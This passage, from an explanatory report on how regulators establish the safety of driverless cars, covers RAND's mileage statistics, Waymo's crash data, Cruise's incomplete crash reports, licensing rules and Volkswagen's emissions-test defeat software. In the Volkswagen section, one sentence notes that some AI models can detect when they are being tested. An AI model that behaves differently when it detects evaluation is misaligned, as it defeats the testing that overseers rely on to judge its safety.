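For the last row, let h be the human rate and λ the lower rate of the car. To have an 80% chance of proving the difference at 95% confidence, the car must drive

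n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ)]²

The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very hard to prove. If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance rises from 11 billion to 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a car safe before release by test-driving alone, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They called for simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and other methods, but warned that even these might not establish that a car is safe. They therefore wanted pilot projects on public roads, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

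### Waymo's record

When the RAND report appeared, Google had 55 self-driving cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Nearly all the evidence that RAND said developers could not collect before release has come from a service that was already operating.

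In late September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. These were still its latest figures in late November. The result was similar in March, when Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, pointed out that the September release was the first to express the results as numbers of crashes avoided. The release lists 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

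The gap is too large to be luck, even with a total of only three. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The difference would remain statistically significant unless the human figure were more than six times too high. One weakness is that Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Because the total is so small, a few unknown cases could noticeably change the estimate if those injuries were serious.

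The 271 million miles do not meet RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death, because they fall slightly short and include fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed him. Neither crash suggests bad driving by the Waymo, but both deaths count because the comparison with human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, for Waymos and humans alike.

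Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low, but its other figures allow a rough one. Fatal crashes count as serious crashes, so there can have been about three fatal crashes at most, unless some are among the unknown cases. On similar roads, human-driven cars are in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, according to data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. At that rate, they would be in about six over 271 million miles. Three is encouraging, but at the human rate, three or fewer would still occur by chance about 15% of the time.

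### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The method comes from a series of company studies. The main one, peer-reviewed and covering 56.7 million miles, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). For Waymo's cars, it uses the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. For human drivers, the researchers:

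1. Take police-reported crashes from state records for the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and anything other than passenger vehicles.
2. Count the vehicles in those crashes and divide by the miles people drove there.
3. Raise the figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

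The second step counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because Waymo's mileage covers only its own car in a collision. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The per-vehicle rate is therefore the fair comparison, and using the per-crash rate would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

The correction for unreported crashes is less certain, because it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Removing it would reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction to serious crashes.

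The choice of streets matters more. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS made their own comparison, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. If the correction were applied to IIHS's figure, Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%.

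Waymo is right to compare its cars with people driving on the same busy streets. But the 90% figure depends on a model of how risk varies within a city. Other researchers can check that model because Waymo publishes the crash and mileage data for each small map square.

To address the reporting problem another way, IIHS researchers also read the accounts of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard. By this measure, driverless Waymos crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The difference was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but there was almost none in Austin, where the sample was small. The judgements are subjective, but the method doesn't require an assumption about how many human crashes go unreported, and the result still clearly favours Waymo.

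Neither comparison fully accounts for empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with no occupants to injure. The lack of occupants can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle are also down by 82%. Empty driving also adds traffic. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If each mile of a passenger's trip takes two miles of Waymo driving, replacing a private car with a Waymo cuts injury crashes by about 64% per trip, not 82%.

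The mileage figures come from Waymo, and IIHS had to use them too because no national rule requires operators to report how far their cars drive. But Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to make an average injury record look like the one it reports.

### A series of versions

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that every mile tests the same car. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, says explicitly in a mailing-list exchange that the system and the way people use it must stay the same (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo's record combines many software releases and more than one generation of hardware. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the totals.

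Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that recent versions drove most of them. This is a good answer for deaths but not for injuries. In March 2026 Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, while Waymo's cars would have about 3. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, a month of driving would bring about 23 injury crashes instead of 12. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect that change nearly 90% of the time.

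The same month would provide almost no evidence about deaths. Even if the cars had the death rate RAND used for human drivers, there would be an 83% chance of no deaths that month. A regulator would have to assume that an update that does not increase injuries does not increase deaths either. That is plausible, but human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for each death, and this ratio may not hold for software that makes different mistakes.

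Before releasing a new version, Waymo tests it against the company's own acceptance criteria. It does not use its crash record to decide whether the version is safe enough. It sets out its general reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of the evidence comes from simulation, as Kalra and Paddock recommended. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can't include new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

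The crash totals are therefore best read as evidence about Waymo's process for approving releases. A process that has produced many safe versions will probably produce another, especially for the same streets. This claim is weaker than a certification of version v, and it weakens further when Waymo moves to a new kind of road. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them.

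### School buses and closed freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around such a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By late November the school district in Austin had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. During one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. According to the district, five came after Waymo said it had changed the software to fix the problem.

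In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles by updating their software. The district reported further passes after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation.

Waymo said nobody was injured when its cars passed the stopped buses, so none of these incidents would appear in its injury figures. For Austin, those figures list no serious-injury crashes through June 2026, across 21 million miles. Human drivers would have had three or four over that distance. A car can pass many stopped buses before a child steps out at the wrong moment, so the crash count may stay at zero for a long time even though passing the buses is dangerous.

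State school-transport officials estimate that human drivers also pass school buses illegally tens of millions of times a year. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet, so it isn't clear whether they do worse than people. But unlike one driver's mistake, a fault in Waymo's software can recur in every car that runs it. Waymo's illegal passes were easy to detect because many Austin buses carry cameras. Testers could have looked for the fault before release using a parked bus with a working stop arm, though they would have needed to include enough variations of the scene to find it.

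The freeway service had a similar problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. After its cars drove into construction zones in the spring of 2026, it suspended freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and resumed gradually from late July. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to drive around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and the company again suspended freeway rides nationwide.

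According to Waymo, neither incident led to a collision or injury. Here, too, monitoring found the fault and later showed that the first correction had not removed it. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have missed both the fault and the failed correction.

### Reports that cannot rank companies

Waymo's crash rates can be calculated because it volunteers its mileage. Other companies don't, so people who want to compare them often turn to reports that regulators collect. California has required companies to report disengagements, which occur when a test car's automation switches off or the human supervisor takes over, and NHTSA collects crash reports. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that neither set of reports is enough by itself to rank driving systems, because regulators designed both for oversight.

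Suppose company A tests on quiet suburban roads and reports one disengagement every 20,000 miles, while company B tests in a crowded city centre and reports one every 5,000. B's software could easily be better at driving. B may also have told its supervisors to take over at the first doubt, which makes the tests safer but leads to more frequent disengagements. California's reports also omitted simulations, tests on private roads and some driving outside the state. The state has since changed its reporting rules, which complicates comparisons over time.

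Crash reports record actual harm, but a company whose cars drive more will normally have more crashes. IIHS judged that 89 crashes reported by Waymo and 50 reported by Cruise, its former rival, were serious enough for a police report. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these numbers which company's cars crashed more often per mile. Companies also sent several reports about the same event, so IIHS had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents.

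*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crashes for every company that reports to NHTSA. This can show what kinds of crash a system tends to have, but not how often it has them. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These make up about 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, only because other types of crash have fallen much further. In the IIHS data, Waymos were hit from behind far more often than they hit the car in front.

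Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an "evaluation contract". It would state the claim, the outcome used to measure it, the denominator (distance or number of uses), the conditions covered, and how the events were recorded. It would also state who controls the data and who chose the comparison group. Lin and colleagues want open methods and, where possible, independent replication, because the company running a system usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result.

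The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested whether it would prevent bad comparisons. Waymo's crash figures already meet many of its requirements, which is largely why they are more convincing than raw counts. But the contract would also make it hard for readers to miss that "95% fewer serious crashes" refers to injuries on surface streets in five urban areas and doesn't cover school buses or freeway closures.

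Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. This missing data would be simple to supply, and researchers could use it to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo and to check whether Waymo's rate changes as it expands.

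## Licensing driverless cars: Cruise in California, the British statute and the UN rules

Waymo can choose whether to publish its mileage because American federal law requires very little of a driverless car before it goes on the road. Under self-certification, a car only has to meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of the standards tests how well software drives, so an ordinary car with driving software added can meet all of them. If the software later proves dangerous, NHTSA can order a recall.

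In the United States, each state decides whether driverless cars may use its public roads, and some states require much more than others. A British law gives that decision to a national authority, and a UN body adopted international rules in June 2026. No company can drive its car far enough before release to prove it safe, so all of these regimes accept weaker evidence in advance and rely on monitoring afterward.

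### Cruise's permits

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), was the first company to get a CPUC permit for cars with nobody at the wheel. According to CPUC, the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog.

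On August 10, 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. It had checked their applications against its licensing requirements, including measures for passenger safety. In the commission's announcement (CPUC, 2023), Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged that the state did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The approval therefore widened Cruise's operating domain considerably without establishing that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

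### The crash of October 2, 2023

Less than two months later, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

The engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and stayed put to investigate. The software lost track of where she was and classified the impact as a side collision, for which its programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so it drove on and dragged her. Exponent's analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which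 Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC.

Road testing over the distance Cruise had driven would probably not have found this fault. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, they had a 5% to 39% chance of meeting at least one such case over that distance. For a 95% chance, they would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles.

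Simulation would have been much quicker. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its old driving data and simulating comparable situations, then wrote an update that would have kept the car still. A tester could probably have found the fault in simulation before release, but would first have had to think of a person trapped under the car, just as someone had to think of the school buses in Waymo's case.

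### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise met the DMV, NHTSA and city officials that day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video shown to the department ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

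On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the permit for driverless testing. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later, then recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel's account is more favorable to Cruise. Employees had meant to play the full 45-second video and rely on it to show what had happened, but a poor internet connection probably kept the DMV and NHTSA from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm could not determine which video the DMV had seen. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, although it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

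The law firm, whose clients were Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's.

The written reports are harder to excuse. At the time, NHTSA required operators to report certain crashes within a day and again on the tenth day, describing what happened before, during and after. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first included it on November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, under which Cruise paid $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*,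 a statement from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The CPUC fined Cruise another $112,500, Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce that December, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business a year later.

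The episode seriously weakens the case for simply replacing advance tests with monitoring. Someone who read only Cruise's first two reports would have learned that the driver of a Nissan had knocked a pedestrian in front of a Cruise car, which braked but could not avoid her, and would reasonably have blamed the Nissan's driver and looked no further. The software fault appeared only after the Cruise car first stopped, and Cruise held nearly all the evidence about it. Merck likewise held evidence about Vioxx that readers of the published trial paper lacked, since the paper left out three heart attacks.

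A regulator's records can be wrong even when it has the evidence. NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting with Cruise, yet the written crash report remained incomplete for a month. Regulators are better protected when they can demand the original recordings, and when several agencies get the evidence separately and compare what they received.

The consent order also required Cruise to send NHTSA reports every 90 days on its mileage by zip code, its important software updates and its known traffic violations, including those for which police had issued no ticket. IIHS researchers want every operator to report mileage in much this way, but NHTSA got this data from only one company, through a settlement after a crash.

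### California's new rules

California rewrote its rules in April 2026. Before a company can apply to deploy driverless vehicles commercially, it must now test them first with a safety driver and then without one. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

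The 100,000 test miles required for cars are far too few to establish a crash rate. At the rate RAND used for human drivers, that distance would bring fewer than 0.1 reported injuries. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 46% chance of completing it without a reported injury. Based on the company's estimate, the fault in Cruise's cars would have had at most a 1% chance of appearing over that distance. The requirement can reveal little beyond whether a car copes with ordinary traffic in its operating domain.

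The DMV therefore relies mainly on the safety case that each company must now submit. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the department will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA has encouraged for nearly a decade. NHTSA does not approve or comment on these, and manufacturers have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

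Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so a company that the DMV turns down may have trouble finding out how much safer its car needs to be, and an outside researcher has no stated failure rate to check.

A company must also get its permit amended before it makes any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation. The amendment requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 test miles, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. By contrast, the FDA's predetermined change plans list the updates that a maker may release without a new approval.

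Regulators rely on monitoring to establish whether the cars are safe on the road, and the new rules improve that monitoring. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage as well as collisions. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond. If a car illegally passes a school bus, the violation can now enter the official record even if nobody is hurt, with evidence from someone other than the company.

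The DMV can also limit where, how fast or in what weather a fleet drives, instead of suspending the whole permit. In November, for example, it banned Waymo from driving on freeways. This power makes it easier to act early, since a regulator may hesitate to shut down an entire service over a fault that has not yet injured anyone.

### A federal safety case that nobody approves

A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require safety cases nationally but would not require anyone to approve them. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft released in January 2026 would require a maker to complete a safety case for each version of its driving system, certify that it had done so, and give the document to NHTSA on request. The safety case would have to explain, among other things, how the car responds to pedestrians, emergency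 vehicles and school buses.

This would extend self-certification to driving ability. It would also require makers to report their total miles every quarter for at least five years, which would supply some of the data missing now.

The law firm foresees a problem with enforcement. Federal car standards must be "stated in objective terms", but the draft's test is whether a car can respond "appropriately" to hazards that are "likely" to be present. NHTSA could easily tell whether a safety case was missing a chapter. But if it found the chapter on pedestrians unconvincing, the maker could disagree and might well win in court.

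The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of a driverless vehicle whose maker had developed a safety case. This could end much of California's advance review, leaving the maker's own check as the main one before release. Sidley thinks states might still be able to revoke an existing operating licence.

A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, as Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. But the parts of a large transport bill that the Energy and Commerce Committee had passed by June contained no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Another part of the transport bill contained rules for automated trucks that resemble the SELF DRIVE Act in many ways. Bills that have not passed by the end of this Congress, in early January 2027, will lapse.

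### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport decide which vehicles may drive themselves in Great Britain. A vehicle must first satisfy the "self-driving test", which requires it to be capable of travelling safely and legally with no person controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences. The minister assesses the vehicle for the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself.

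The minister must consult a statement of safety principles to determine what "acceptably safe" means. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the government proposed ten principles in June 2026, in a consultation that ran until September.

This is a higher standard than the average human driver, with whom Waymo compares its cars, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since crash records don't classify all drivers as careful or careless. Suppose careful and competent drivers have half the average American death rate. By RAND's method, a car would need to drive about 550 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as they are, double the original figure.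 A minister who authorises a new vehicle can't have that evidence, and must rely on indirect arguments that the vehicle meets the standard.

The authorisation specifies the vehicle's automated features, the conditions for their use and whether they need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over when asked. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and its central duty is to ensure that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. A software update that made the car unsafe would breach that duty even if it caused no crash. A licensed operator must also oversee journeys without a user-in-charge.

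While an authorised feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities must deal with the company. The user is still responsible for things like insurance, and must take back control when the car gives proper warning, after which the immunity ends. This is fairer than blaming a passenger for a software fault, and it puts pressure on the people who can fix the software. But it makes a mistaken authorisation more dangerous, because nobody in the car has a duty to watch for errors.

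The minister must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish annual reports on their performance against the safety principles, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). If a company breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to correct the problem or make amends, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold information they were required to provide, and an omission like Cruise's is an obvious target. The penalties are heavier when someone dies or is seriously injured.

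Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. The most detailed public account of the Cruise crash and its aftermath came from firms working for the company.

Under the Act, Britain approves in advance the claims that a vehicle can drive safely and legally in a stated operating domain and that a fit company is responsible for it. Monitoring has to show that both claims remain true. Most of this is not yet in operation, but the part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services, such as driverless taxis and buses, came into force on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.

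The government also asked for evidence on how authorisation, data collection, enforcement and investigations should work. The call for evidence closed in March 2026, but the government had not formally responded when the law firm Simmons & Simmons reviewed progress in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. A 2018 law allowed ministers to list vehicles as automated, but they had not listed any by June 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). So nobody knows yet how strictly a minister will interpret "careful and competent" when a company applies.

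### The UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It comes in two legal forms because countries regulate cars differently. A UN Regulation is for places such as the EU, Britain and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and normally accepts approvals from other participating countries. A Global Technical Regulation can also suit countries that use self-certification, including the United States. A country that votes for one must consider adopting it but doesn't have to adopt it.

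The rules require several kinds of evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises:

- **Safety management:** the maker must have a system for finding and controlling risks from design through to use on the road, and auditors examine it.
- **Safety case:** the maker must argue, with evidence, that the car can safely perform the whole task of driving.
- **Tests:** the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
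- **In-service reporting:** the maker must monitor the cars after release and report on their safety.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that there is no single pass mark for performance. Makers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). This makes a small number of physical tests more useful than their mileage suggests. If a simulator predicts that a car will stop two metres short of a dummy pedestrian, but the car hits the dummy on the track, the authority has reason to doubt thousands of other simulated results. If predictions match track results across many varied scenes, the simulations deserve more trust, at least for similar scenes.

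Kuch and Kirmes suggested audits for systems whose inner workings nobody can read. The weakness of an audit is that a company may have good procedures and not follow them. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, and an auditor who read it a month before the crash might have been satisfied. On the night of the crash, staff "aborted" the playbook because it was "too manually intensive", according to an employee quoted in the report that Cruise filed.

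Under the UN rules, an authority can therefore accept in advance that the maker manages risk competently, that its safety case is convincing, and that the car passed a sample of tests. It must rely on in-service reporting for the actual crash rate, which again depends on the maker's honesty. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

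New UN Regulations usually take effect about six months after countries receive formal notice of them, so the rules for driverless cars would take effect in early 2027. Governments also have to amend older UN rules that assume a human driver. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, with similar requirements for audits, tests and reporting. As adopted, they covered at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

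### Tesla in the Netherlands

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software developed largely on American roads. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, less automated than a driverless car. The driver remains legally responsible and must be ready to take over immediately.

The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that testing took 18 months. Electrek (2026) reports that the tests included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and more than 13,000 rides with customers. Parts of the system fell under an existing UN regulation on driver assistance. For the rest, the RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which lets a country approve technology that the common rules do not yet cover.

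The distance is about a million miles. At the American death rate that RAND used, human drivers would have about a 1% chance of a fatal crash over that distance, so a record without one would be almost no evidence about the system's fatal crash rate. A driver was also supervising the system. If the driver prevents a crash, the record reflects the driver's skill as well as the software's, and it may not predict what happens once customers are used to the system and pay less attention.

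Tesla also cited billions of kilometres of driving, which heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* took to be worldwide data. But the RDW said that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, the American crash record is weak evidence about the version on Dutch roads. The RDW had more direct evidence. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* said that it had analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe, collected its own data, and was continuing to monitor the system in use.

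The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands, so a Dutch driver would probably have had to switch the system off at the German border. The RDW soon told the European Commission that it would seek EU-wide approval. Its general manager for type approvals supported the case by citing the difficulty of driving in the Netherlands, with its narrow streets and many cyclists (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

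That argument is reasonable for cyclists but less reassuring for mountain roads, which the Netherlands doesn't have, or for long winters of snow and ice. Other countries could run the European version on their own roads with trained drivers and count how often they had to intervene. A few weeks of this could reveal a large distribution shift before customers encountered it, though it would not measure the risk of death.

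## Car emissions: approved in the laboratory, measured on the road

Vehicle authorities like the RDW also approve ordinary cars, which includes checking their exhaust emissions. Engines are not learning systems, but regulators have measured the gap between approved emissions and emissions on the road in more detail than anyone has measured a similar gap for AI. They found two different causes. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the test and changed how the engine ran during it. Plug-in hybrids passed a test whose result depended on an assumption about how much their owners would drive on battery power.

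### Volkswagen's diesels

American carmakers certify the crash safety of their cars themselves, but they need approval for emissions before sale. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the emissions test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car on rollers in a laboratory, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars but also makes the test easy to recognise.

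Volkswagen installed software that detected the emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and breathing problems, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

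DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the discovery to 2014 work by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. The researchers drove three diesel cars on public roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The excess was so large that three cars were enough to reveal it, and the BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road.

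Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for an update that did little. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Because Volkswagen needed a new certificate every model year, the regulators had leverage that the FDA lacked when it negotiated with Merck over the Vioxx label.

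More laboratory testing would not have helped, because the cars' software could detect a laboratory test and would have passed every time. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested. The remedy had to be a test that the software could not easily detect. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that the EPA told carmakers it was adding tests designed to find such software, but declined to say what they were.

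Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments measuring the exhaust. Traffic, weather and route vary within set limits. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU has since cut that to 1.1 times. National authorities must also check a minimum number of vehicles already on the market each year, roughly one for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

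### An assumption about the driver

The road tests enforce limits on nitrogen oxides and particles. For carbon dioxide, the EU sets each carmaker a target for average emissions across the new cars it sells, and calculates that average from laboratory figures. This works tolerably for petrol and diesel cars but has worked badly for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the grid.

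A plug-in hybrid's emissions depend heavily on how often its owner plugs it in, which no laboratory can observe. Testers therefore measure the car twice. They charge it fully and repeat the driving cycle until the battery is nearly drained, then measure it again with the battery depleted. The official figure is a weighted average of the two:

official CO2 = UF × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − UF) × (CO2 in engine mode)

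UF is the utility factor, the share of its distance that the car will supposedly cover in battery mode. It rises with the car's range on a full battery. Under the formula in force until 2024, a car with a range of 60 km had a utility factor of about 80%.

Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, compared this with records from about a million plug-in hybrids that owners had registered between 2021 and 2023. On average, the cars covered about 40% of their distance in battery mode. They burned 2.8 litres of fuel per 100 km in that mode and 7.4 litres in engine mode, so the two shares give

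assumed share: 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 7.4 = 3.7 litres per 100 km

observed share: 0.4 × 2.8 + 0.6 × 7.4 = 5.6 litres per 100 km

The second figure is close to the 5.9 litres the cars actually averaged. But their official average was only about 1.5 litres, and the wrong share of battery driving can't fully explain that gap. Even if drivers had used battery mode 80% of the time, the cars would have burned more than twice the official amount.

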